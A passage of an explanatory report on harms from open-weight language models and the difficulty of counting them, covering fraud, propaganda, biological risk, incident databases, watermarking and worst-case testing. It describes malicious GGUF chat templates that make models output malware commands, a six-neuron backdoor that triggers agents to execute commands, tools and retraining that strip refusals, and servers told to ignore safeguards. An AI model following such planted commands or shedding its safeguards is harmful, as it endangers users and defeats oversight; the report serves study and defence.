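Those ratings measure what the tools could do, not actual misuse. Most people would also need considerable expertise to use such a tool, and they would still have to turn a design into a weapon. But the figures show that many of the more specialised tools are already public, so the argument about openness can't be settled by looking only at chatbots.

According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the international report concludes that advanced language models can give detailed technical information on biology and chemistry that might make misuse easier, though developers have added safeguards in response.

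No public evidence shows that anyone has carried out a major biological or chemical attack with a model's help. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) treats the first such attack as still to come. Stephen Casper and his co-authors make nine predictions about how it might happen. If an attack occurs, people can use these predictions to judge the paper's reasoning, but they aren't evidence that one is likely. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, also discusses a growing risk that open models will spread among malicious groups faster than governments respond.

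The absence of attacks is only somewhat reassuring. If the chance of an attack were 2% a year, there would be about a 90% chance of five years without one. That risk could not be distinguished from no risk at all after only a few years without an attack, yet most people would consider a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe unacceptable.

### Harm without ill intent

People can also be harmed when they use an open model for innocent purposes. Someone may have tampered with the file they downloaded, or the model may give slanted answers on political subjects. Users may also set up a model on a server and forget about it, leaving it where strangers can find it.

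People who run language models at home usually download them in a format called GGUF. Besides the weights, each file contains a chat template, a short piece of text and code that arranges the user's messages before they go to the model. Few users look at the template. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes how attackers have used both the template and the empty space at the end of the file.

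In the main campaign, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, the attacker first uploaded a working model with a malicious Windows program added after the weights. Software that runs models ignores anything there, so the model behaved normally. Later the attacker changed the template to make the model include a command in its answers. Anyone who ran that command would unpack the hidden program, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer. A user who had asked for help with a spreadsheet might well trust a command that seemed to come from the model. A second campaign targeted coding agents, which can run commands by themselves.

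Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and some people may have downloaded a file twice or never opened it, while many would not have run the command. Five models in more than three million is a very low rate, but the scan could find only the tricks it was looking for, and Düzgün showed in the laboratory that attackers could hide things in other parts of the file. The site that published the scan also promotes a tool for detecting such files, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious.

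Changes to a model's weights are much harder to spot than a malicious program at the end of a file, which a scanner can look for. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated that editing as few as six neurons, the small units in a model's network, could plant a backdoor. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that the altered models made AI agents execute commands when a trigger appeared. The demonstration doesn't show that anyone has published such a model, but if somebody did, models derived from it could inherit the backdoor.

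Political bias is easier to measure because testers can ask every model the same questions. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI, a US government body, chose which narratives to test, so its figure is not a neutral measure of overall bias. Still, a school that installed a DeepSeek model for history homework might not know that it treats some subjects differently.

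Anyone who finds such a bias in an open model can retrain the model to answer differently. But people can also retrain a model to make it more biased, as Dougan proposed to do with articles from TASS. If he published the result under a neutral name, someone downloading it would have little reason to suspect the bias.

Bias can also enter a model without its developer's knowledge. Recorded Future warns that large amounts of pro-Russian text online may end up in AI training data and search results, and Dougan has said that he wants this to happen. That would affect closed models as much as open ones. Testing a model's answers can show that it is biased, but finding out whether those answers have misled anyone would require studying the people who read them.

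Forgotten servers are a more ordinary danger. A small business that runs an open model on its own server has to keep the software updated, and the updates may stop when the employee responsible changes jobs. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of installations of open models over 293 days. They found that criminals could easily take over many of these computers and use them to produce spam, scam messages or disinformation, according to Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. The owner would pay for the electricity, and investigators might trace the messages to the owner.

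Attackers look for these servers. Akamai, which runs security services for websites, set up a decoy that looked like a computer running a language model. An attacker installed a program on it, disguised as a normal system process, that opened a back door and could install software for mining cryptocurrency. The attacker seems to have wanted the computer more than the model, which makes sense because machines that run AI tend to be powerful. Nobody lost anything because the target was a decoy, but a real server with the same weakness would have been just as easy to break into.

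It is unclear who should look after these installations. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Microsoft, before releasing its open models, assesses the risks of people running them on servers exposed to the internet. Meta would not discuss developers' responsibilities to the public when others misuse their models, but pointed to its safety tools and responsible-use guide, which will not help with servers whose owners have forgotten they exist.

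### How the evidence compares

The table ranks these harms by how strong the evidence is that they have happened, not by how bad they would be. A successful biological attack could be far worse than everything else in the table.

| Rank | Harm | Best evidence | What nobody has shown | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Fraud and malicious software** | LameHug used Qwen in attacks on Ukrainian government bodies | How much damage the model added, or how much money fraud victims lost | Use in real attacks; extra harm unproven |
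| 2 | **Propaganda** | CopyCop very likely wrote articles with its own copy of Llama, and its stories spread widely | That the model caused the spread, or that readers changed their minds | Use without proven effect |
| 3 | **Harm without ill intent** | Five malicious models had 2,428 downloads, and an attacker broke into Akamai's decoy | How many users' computers the malicious models infected, or whether biased answers misled anyone | Real faults and attacks; harm to users unproven |
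| 4 | **Biological and chemical weapons** | Experts see a growing risk, and many design tools are open and lack safeguards | That a model has helped anyone carry out an attack | Possibility only |

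## Why are harms from open models so hard to count?

Investigators could link CopyCop to Llama mainly because its operators were careless and Dougan was talkative. Most people who misuse a model on their own computers leave much less evidence. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who studies the effects of open models, said in Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* (October 2024) that with malicious use, "you very rarely accrue clear evidence of harm". He gave the example of election interference, where people may know it is happening but often can't tell who is behind it or whether that person used a language model.

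### From the download to the damage

In a hypothetical case, a man downloads a version of Qwen that someone has modified so that it no longer refuses requests. He uses it to write 5,000 emails about a cryptocurrency fund that doesn't exist, and one pensioner sends him $20,000.

When someone downloads a model from Hugging Face, the site's download counter goes up by one. The counter doesn't show what the person wants the model for, and it doesn't change if they copy the file from a friend instead.

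When someone runs an open model on their own laptop, their use leaves no trace that anyone else can see. If they used a company that hosts models, the host would at least know which model they were using. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that developers could work with such hosts to watch for abuse.

Companies that filter spam can then examine the emails, but they can't tell from the text which model, if any, wrote them.

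The pensioner may not realise for months that the fund is fake, and may then be too ashamed to tell anyone. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a consumer organisation).

The FBI's internet crime centre received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of them, or 6%, mentioned AI. The share of frauds that used AI could be much higher, since a victim who received a well-written email has no reason to mention AI. But some complaints may have mentioned AI only because the fraudster was advertising an AI trading program.

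Mengesha and colleagues adjust for victims who don't complain. About 62,000 of the 2025 complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. If only one victim in 20 complains, there were about 1.24 million victims. But that multiplier comes from surveys conducted between 2005 and 2017, which covered all sorts of consumer fraud. Someone who has lost her savings is probably more likely to complain than someone who has paid for useless diet pills, which would make 20 too high. However, the 4.8% of surveyed victims who complained includes people who complained only to other bodies, not the FBI, which would make 20 too low.

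Suppose the police do catch the man, and his laptop contains every request he made. They would know that the model wrote the email, but not how much harm it added. Without it, he might have used a closed chatbot, copied an old scam letter or written his own, and the pensioner might have lost the same $20,000. Nobody can rerun the year without the model. In the biology trials, researchers could compare novices with and without a model, but they can't recruit working fraudsters for a similar experiment. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly assessed what open models added to the risk. People also disagree about which alternative open models should be compared with.

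### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's output that a computer can detect, could in theory restore the missing link between the email and the model. In a common method for text, software uses a secret key to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" each time the model chooses a token, which is a word or part of a word. The software then makes the model more likely to choose a green token. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 200-token passage without the watermark will contain about 50 green tokens, and rarely more than 65. A passage of that length with 100 green tokens almost certainly has the watermark.

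This suits closed models because the company runs the software that chooses the tokens. Someone running an open model can use software without the nudge. Tse and colleagues point out that the same is true of the labels companies attach to AI-generated images.

Researchers have therefore tried to train watermarks into the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested several on a small Llama 2 model. Nearly all survived compression, but none survived extensive fine-tuning. A detector set to wrongly flag at most 5% of ordinary passages recognised one watermark in 99% of passages from the unaltered model, but in only 35% after 500 steps of fine-tuning on general web text and 22% after 2,500.

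*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness, that merging models can make a watermark harder to detect. People often combine the weights of two or more models to get the skills of each, and Hugging Face hosts over 40,000 of these merged models. The researchers simulated a merge at every step of the watermark's training, which improved detection by an average of 25 percentage points for one common merging method. But ordinary fine-tuning still reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 40%.

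The people in these scenarios weren't trying to remove the watermark, but a fraudster could try, or could pick one of the many models that never had one. As with the popular language models, Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing methods in the documentation of the image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes.

Even a durable watermark would identify only the model, not the person using it, because everyone who downloads a model gets the same weights. False alarms would also spoil a count. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary text would flag 10,000 out of a million emails written by people, which could easily exceed the number of real scams.

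Fingerprinting doesn't require the developer to add anything before release. It can compare weights to show whether one model came from another, and *SELF* (2025) also describes methods that compare models' responses to the same inputs. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), derivatives tend to stay close to their source, although extensive retraining can defeat methods that compare weights directly.

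All these methods need access to the suspect model, to its weights or at least its answers, and the pensioner has only an email. The police could use a fingerprint to identify the model on a laptop they had seized, and Hugging Face could use one to find relatives of a dangerous model. But nobody could use one to count the scam emails a model had written.

### What incident databases leave out

Some cases reach public lists. Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news automatically and sorts it with language models. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

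Before a case can appear in either database, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it and make a record that survives. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half the cases that reached each of these six steps passed it, the database would contain only one case in 64. The pensioner's case would probably fail at the second step, because nobody would know that AI was involved.

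Even when a case is recorded, the maker of the AI tool may be unknown. The AI Incident Database's *unknown image generator developers* page includes an incident at a Louisiana middle school, where students reportedly shared AI-generated nude images of classmates. After students displayed the images on a school bus, one of the girls depicted got into a fight, and the school expelled her. The database lists the maker of the tool as unknown.

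Famous companies are much easier to identify. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted which organisations had deployed the systems in the database. Tesla had 39 incidents, Facebook 36 and Google 28, while "unknown" had 23, or 4% of the total. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Newspapers have good reason to cover a car or chatbot that their readers use, so these counts don't show that Tesla does more harm than all the unidentified people put together.

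The lists also depend on a small number of volunteers. 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that one prolific contributor often supplies many of the articles about an incident. One such contributor stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains that incident databases rarely include harms that build up slowly, because the databases record distinct events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found the same gap for problems such as growing dependence on a chatbot. None of its cases included a child's own account.

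Databases can overcount too. The OECD's monitor may list one event several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart. A single entry can cover one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Two entries that summarised wider problems accounted for nearly all of the increase in cases.

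Trends in incident reports are hard to interpret because attention to AI changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, but that journalists may lose interest as it becomes routine. AI companies' own figures have a different bias, since a company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it. Those figures also mix harm that happened with harm the company prevented. Companies may know more than they publish, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse reports that stay inside the company.

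Laws that require companies to report incidents could fill some of these gaps, but Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing ones as narrow. California's law covers only the most serious incidents at a few leading developers, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. Even under a broader law, a developer could report only what it knows, and the developer of an open model wouldn't know about the pensioner.

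### How far wrong a count can be

Unequal detection can reverse a comparison between open and closed models. Suppose, hypothetically, that people misuse a closed system 1,000 times in a year and the provider detects 80% of the cases. People misuse open models 4,000 times in the same year, but only 2% of those cases are discovered. The public record will show 800 cases for the closed system and 80 for open models. The closed system will look ten times worse, although people misused open models four times as often.

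Now suppose journalists become interested in open models the following year, and 4% of cases come to light. The record will contain 160 cases, twice as many as before, even if the amount of misuse hasn't changed.

Nobody knows the actual detection rate for open models. An observer who sees only the 80 cases can't tell whether they are 2% of 4,000 misuses or 80% of 100. The short list therefore doesn't prove that open models do little harm, since most cases may have gone undetected, or that they do enormous harm, since most may have been found.

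The easier a harm is to notice, the more strongly a lack of known cases suggests that it hasn't happened. If each case had a 2% chance of coming to light, there would be about an even chance that 34 cases could occur without anyone hearing of one. If each had a 90% chance, the chance of missing both of two cases would be only 1%. A mass poisoning would be hard to overlook, so if nobody has heard of one, there probably hasn't been one. A lack of court cases about scam letters written on laptops is only weak evidence of how many people write them.

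Instead of counting cases, an analyst could try to calculate the harm:

**harm = users × share who misuse the model × success rate × damage per success**

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a million users and 0.1% of them each try one scam. If 5% of the scams succeed and each success costs the victim $2,000, the total loss is $100,000. If the analyst knows each of these four numbers only to within a factor of three, the true number of users could be anywhere from 333,000 to 3 million.

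If the errors in the four estimates are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. The combined uncertainty is then 3 raised to the square root of the number of errors, which is 3², or about nine times either way, and the true harm could plausibly be anywhere from $11,000 to $900,000. If the estimates are all too high or all too low, the errors don't cancel out. The uncertainty is then 3⁴, or 81 times, and the harm could be as little as $1,200 or as much as $8.1 million.

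Errors in estimating harm could easily all be in the same direction. For example, an analyst who relies on news stories will read mostly about large, successful scams, and may overestimate how often people attempt them, how often they work and how much they cost. Bommasani also warned that researchers aren't good at predicting how malicious people behave, and that attackers range from people with few resources to nation states. A single average for all of them could be far off.

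Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. If the errors in the example are independent, the highest figure is 81 times the lowest, just within that limit. If the errors are in the same direction, it is more than 6,500 times the lowest. They prefer to study trends, because a constant bias cancels out when one year is compared with the next. But the bias may not stay constant, because the share of misuse that comes to light may change as people move from hosted models to local ones.

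### The dark figure of crime

Criminologists call crime that never enters the official record the "dark figure". The idea goes back to the Belgian scholar Adolphe Quetelet in the nineteenth century. The size of the dark figure varies by type of crime. Police records are fairly accurate for car theft, partly because owners need a police report to claim on their insurance, but they miss a great deal of sexual assault.

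Researchers estimate how much crime is missing from official figures by asking a representative sample of people whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they didn't report. The US government's survey covers about 240,000 people. Such surveys usually find at least twice as much crime as those figures show. Other surveys ask people, in confidence, about crimes they have committed themselves.

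Researchers can also estimate the total number of victims by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose a charity knows of 100 deepfake victims in a city and the police know of 50, with 10 people on both lists. The charity has found a fifth of the victims known to the police. If the lists are independent, it has probably found about a fifth of all victims, so the total is about 500. This method would work poorly with the two incident databases because they draw on much of the same news. Both would tend to include famous cases and miss private ones, so the estimate would be too low.

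These methods would measure the total amount of harm better than open models' share of it. A survey could estimate how many people had lost money to fake investments, but the victims couldn't say which model wrote the messages. It would also miss people who don't know they are victims, such as a woman who has never seen the deepfake of herself or a voter who believes a false story. Offenders know more about the tools than victims do, and a teenager might anonymously admit to using a nudify app. But the teenager may not know which model the app runs on, and professional criminals are unlikely to answer a survey.

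### Which harms could anyone count?

Crashes involving self-driving cars can be counted well because a crash is a definite event, the company knows which car was involved, and American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They could also estimate how far the cars had driven, which rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. This let them calculate that crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

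The same researchers could not establish a trend for AI-assisted attacks on large financial companies. In one set of records, data breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflected changes in who contributed data. No source showed which attackers had used AI or how many attacks had failed. The researchers also declined to classify the trend in deepfake investment scams.

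Bommasani made an exception for child abuse imagery and sexual images made without consent, where he considered the evidence comprehensive. These harms are easier to document because the image itself is harmful, so an analyst who finds one doesn't have to prove that it caused later damage. The damage from a scam letter or a false news story depends on what the reader does.

| Harm | What someone could count | What would probably remain unknown |
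|---|---|---|
| **Child abuse imagery** | Images that analysts find and confirm | Privately held images, and which model made most of them |
| **Sexual deepfakes of adults** | Public images, and victims who answer surveys | Victims who never learn of the images |
| **Malicious files disguised as models** | Files on public sites, and their downloads | How many computers they infected |
| **Fraud** | Victims and their losses, through surveys | Whether a model wrote the messages, and which one |
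| **Propaganda** | Articles, and how often people share them | How many people changed their minds |
| **Cyberattacks** | Break-ins that companies detect and report | Whether the attackers used an open model |
| **A major biological attack** | The attack and its victims | How much a model contributed |

The police could improve some of these records by noting which models they find on the computers they seize. The sample would include only people who got caught, so careless beginners would probably be overrepresented. But it would link known crimes to specific models, which download counts and victim surveys can't do.

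## What can be measured indirectly, and what does it show?

People who study open models can't count most of the harm, so they count something connected with it, such as downloads of models that don't refuse requests. These proxy measures are similar to testing a city's sewage to estimate how much cocaine it uses. The test doesn't show who took the drug or whether it hurt them, but it's better than a guess.

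### Downloads and altered copies

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face, which had more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. In the part of the data broken down by region, cumulative downloads rose sixfold in the last year, from 339 million to 2.04 billion.

The number of times a model is downloaded from Hugging Face could be far above or far below its number of users. Hugging Face records a download whenever someone's software requests a model's files. A programmer whose automatic tests fetch a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and offers it to a million customers adds one. People can also get models from other sites, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. Lambert and Brand found that downloads follow the same trends as other data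 on use, so download counts are probably more reliable for comparing models than for counting people.

Most of these downloads are of ordinary models. To get closer to measuring misuse, Lin and colleagues looked for language models without safeguards and found 11,598 among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. But a few popular models pull up the average. The tenth most downloaded had nearly 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of the total.

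10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used keyword searches to find uncensored models and had GPT-5 sort the results. It identified 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. The total is 3,471 without the copies and 11,635 with them. Lambert and Brand leave most such copies out of their count of derivatives. That makes sense for counting new models, but the copies matter to anyone trying to remove a model. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts or its models, but other people's copies remain.

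Removing a model's refusals used to require some knowledge of how the model works inside. In November 2025, a free tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command. The number of original uncensored models published each month then rose from about 89 to about 338.

This doesn't mean that misuse nearly quadrupled. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared, as Ollama made such models easier to install. So the number of uncensored models is a poor guide even to how many people build applications with them.

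The applications are better evidence of what people want. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 (25%) as explicitly malicious, because their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. However, a language model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and the applications averaged about seven each, or about 11,600 in total. Some of the malicious applications may have no users, while a competent criminal would have little reason to publish a working tool.

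An "uncensored" label also doesn't guarantee that a model will comply with every request. An earlier study of 8,608 such models, cited by 10a Labs, found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

### Models on exposed servers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If the owner changes one setting, anyone on the internet can reach the model, and researchers can find it by scanning. *Silent Brothers*, published by SentinelLABS in January 2026, reports the results of the 293-day study of forgotten servers by Censys and SentinelOne, SentinelLABS's parent company. The two companies found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running Ollama this way.

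Many of these computers were rarely available, and the scans found 36% of them only once. About 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all sightings. Only about 5,000 had advanced abilities and were reliably available. In a separate scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 exposed copies of Ollama, but only 1,500 answered when the researchers sent them a question. The totals differ partly because SentinelLABS counted every computer it saw in almost ten months. It may also have counted some more than once, since home internet addresses often change.

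At least 201 of the computers, about one in 870, were running standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because the scans could detect only instructions that a server revealed. Somebody using a model with its refusals already removed wouldn't need such instructions. But some of the 201 owners may have had harmless reasons for using them.

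The scans also showed that 48% of the computers offered models that could use tools, for example to run code or work with other software. A stranger who took over one of these computers could use those tools as well as generate text at the owner's expense.

A scan like this shows which servers are open to outsiders, but not which ones anybody has misused. It also misses everyone who leaves Ollama on its default setting, including a fraudster who runs a model privately on a laptop. The people it finds are more likely to be careless than malicious.

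### What hosting companies record

OpenRouter is a service that passes its customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed its records of more than 100 trillion tokens. By late 2025, open models handled about a third of the tokens. About 52% of the open models' share was roleplay, which includes games, interactive stories and chats with invented characters, and another 15–20% was programming.

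The researchers relied on a Google tool that had sorted about 0.25% of requests by subject, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. They never saw what people wrote. The subjects included programming, translation and education, but the study had no category for fraud, harassment or hacking. A request for a fake letter from a bank would probably have been classed as business writing, and a request for a sexual story about a colleague as roleplay.

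Customers also had to agree to share this information in return for a discount, and someone planning a fraud would have good reason to refuse. Even if one request in 10,000 were part of a scam, the percentages would look the same. The results therefore suggest that most people use hosted open models for entertainment and ordinary work, but they can't show how many misuse them.

Three of the study's five authors worked for OpenRouter and the other two for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The study concludes that no single model dominates and advises developers to use several, which is the service OpenRouter sells. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check the labels against the original requests.

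The biggest gap in the data is local use. Small models' share of the work on OpenRouter was falling, but Aubakirova and colleagues accept that total use of small models may have grown, because these are the models people most often run themselves. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, also questions whether the decline is real.

Download figures support these doubts. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Qwen's models had by far the most downloads, but on OpenRouter they handled 5.6 trillion tokens in a year, compared with 14.4 trillion for DeepSeek's. Downloads give more weight to small models that people can run at home, while OpenRouter's records give more weight to large ones that most people have to rent.

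Mozilla has written that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage", but that figure may come from only one company's records. In its article on Mozilla's research, Business Standard (2026) gives nearly the same figure for open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter. If Mozilla's figure comes from there, it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly or runs a model at home. Open models' share on OpenRouter has since grown, and in June 2026 the five models that processed the most tokens there were all open, although open models still didn't lead in the number of requests.

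### Clues from closed services

Some closed providers publish accounts of the criminals and government-backed groups they catch. SentinelLABS uses these accounts to suggest what attackers might do with exposed Ollama servers. A scammer needs much the same scam letters from any model, so the accounts are a sensible guide to the kinds of misuse, though a poor guide to the amount.

Suppose a closed provider bans one account in 10,000 for fraud. At the same rate, an open model with a million users would have 100 fraudsters. But people who have lost an account, or are afraid of being traced, have a reason to switch to an open model, so the true number could be much higher. It could also be lower, because many fraudsters may prefer a chatbot that needs no setup. The provider's rate also leaves out the fraudsters it didn't catch.

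A developer could get better evidence from the kind of staged release that Casper and colleagues discuss. Before publishing the weights, it could estimate how often people try to misuse that model, instead of borrowing a rate from another. However, the people with most to hide would probably wait until they could download the weights. The results also depend on who takes part. Z.ai would have learned very little about criminals from its two weeks with its security partners.

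Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set lower danger thresholds when testing a model they plan to release openly, since they can't monitor its use afterwards.

### Testing the worst case

A worst-case test measures how dangerous an attacker could make a model by altering it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing it in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

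The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities.

They then trained separate versions for the two dangers. They trained the biology version to search the web and on specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

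The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Its mistakes were mostly general ones, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. It scored below o3 on the challenges, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

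OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below High. But OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 was not its most worrying model.

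Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, though only in biology. The retrained version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable, often by a small margin. But on most of the tests, at least one of the other models already scored about as well as the ordinary version. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological knowledge available from open models but wouldn't greatly advance it.

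OpenAI's researchers did not give the other open models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do, because their training material was limited and the software they connected to the model was fairly simple. A determined attacker might have got more out of it than the researchers did in their "worst case". The tests also left out fraud and propaganda, for which an ordinary uncensored model may be good enough.

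### Why the answer goes out of date

The comparison with other open models covered those people could download in August 2025. By October 2026, they could also download GLM-5.3, the model that attacked Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment. A model that added little to the danger in 2025 would add even less today, but the total danger from open models may have grown a great deal. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if none was much more capable than the one before.

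The result for gpt-oss can also go out of date, although its weights don't change. Most of its improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and giving it a web browser. Somebody could now connect the same weights to a better search tool, or retrain them with methods that didn't exist in 2025.

Few developers publish tests designed for these problems. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, May 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that developers mostly use methods meant for closed models, and proposes criteria for "proportional evaluation", testing that accounts for the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four of the criteria it checked, and most met none. The public therefore has no good estimate of the worst case for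 most of these models.

### Narrowing the range

Most proxy measures provide neither a minimum for the true harm (a lower bound) nor a maximum (an upper bound), because they count something other than harm.

| Measure | What it can establish | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Downloads and derivatives** | Which models are popular, and how easily people can get uncensored ones | Neither |
| **Server scans** | A minimum number of exposed computers | Neither: a lower bound on opportunities for misuse, not on harm |
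| **Hosting records** | How much people use open models on one service, and roughly for what | Neither |
| **Abuse of closed services** | Which kinds of misuse to expect | Neither |
| **Worst-case tests** | What a skilled attacker could probably do with one model at the time | A rough upper bound on how much the model could help with the dangers tested, until tools improve |

Only confirmed cases, in which somebody has traced the damage to an open model, can give a lower bound on harm. For some harms, the total damage from all causes can serve as an upper bound. If investment scams cost a country $1 billion in a year, the ones that involved open models can't have cost more than that.

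Other evidence could bring these bounds closer together. Suppose the police examined the computers of 100 convicted investment fraudsters and found that three of the fraudsters had used an open model to write scam messages. If those 100 people were typical, the true share of fraudsters who used open models this way would probably be between about 0.6% and 8.5%. If they also stole typical amounts, fraudsters who used open models would account for roughly $6 million to $85 million of the losses. That range is wide, but much narrower than zero to $1 billion.

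Fraudsters who get caught may not be typical, and some may have used models on other people's machines. Hosting companies could search their records for the scam messages the police found, and server scans could identify computers that a fraudster might have hijacked. The estimate would still include money the fraudsters would have stolen without a model.

This approach won't work for biological weapons, because there are no convicted attackers whose computers the police could examine. An upper bound would have to come mostly from worst-case tests. Developers or governments would need to repeat these tests on models that are already public whenever the tools improve.

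## How do the harms of proprietary systems differ?

The provider of a closed model can search its own logs for misuse instead of inferring it from download counts or server scans. It can also ban a customer or change the model for everyone overnight. These powers prevent some harm but also create new kinds. Customers and governments depend on one company to notice a problem and admit it, and to keep the service running.

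### What a provider can see

OpenAI's reports on users it has banned show how much a company can learn from its logs. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to Chinese propagandists. One group posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. Its members had also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which explained how they created believable Facebook personas and kept backup accounts in case Facebook caught them. OpenAI could therefore read about their aims and methods as well as their posts. CopyCop's investigators had to piece together similar information from stray remarks and an exposed login page.

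Investigators can also use these logs to find activity that has little to do with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed institute in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a more successful Russian group, which ran a research centre in Latin America through a fake persona called Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports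 to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. So a provider can discover a serious operation even when its model contributed little to it.

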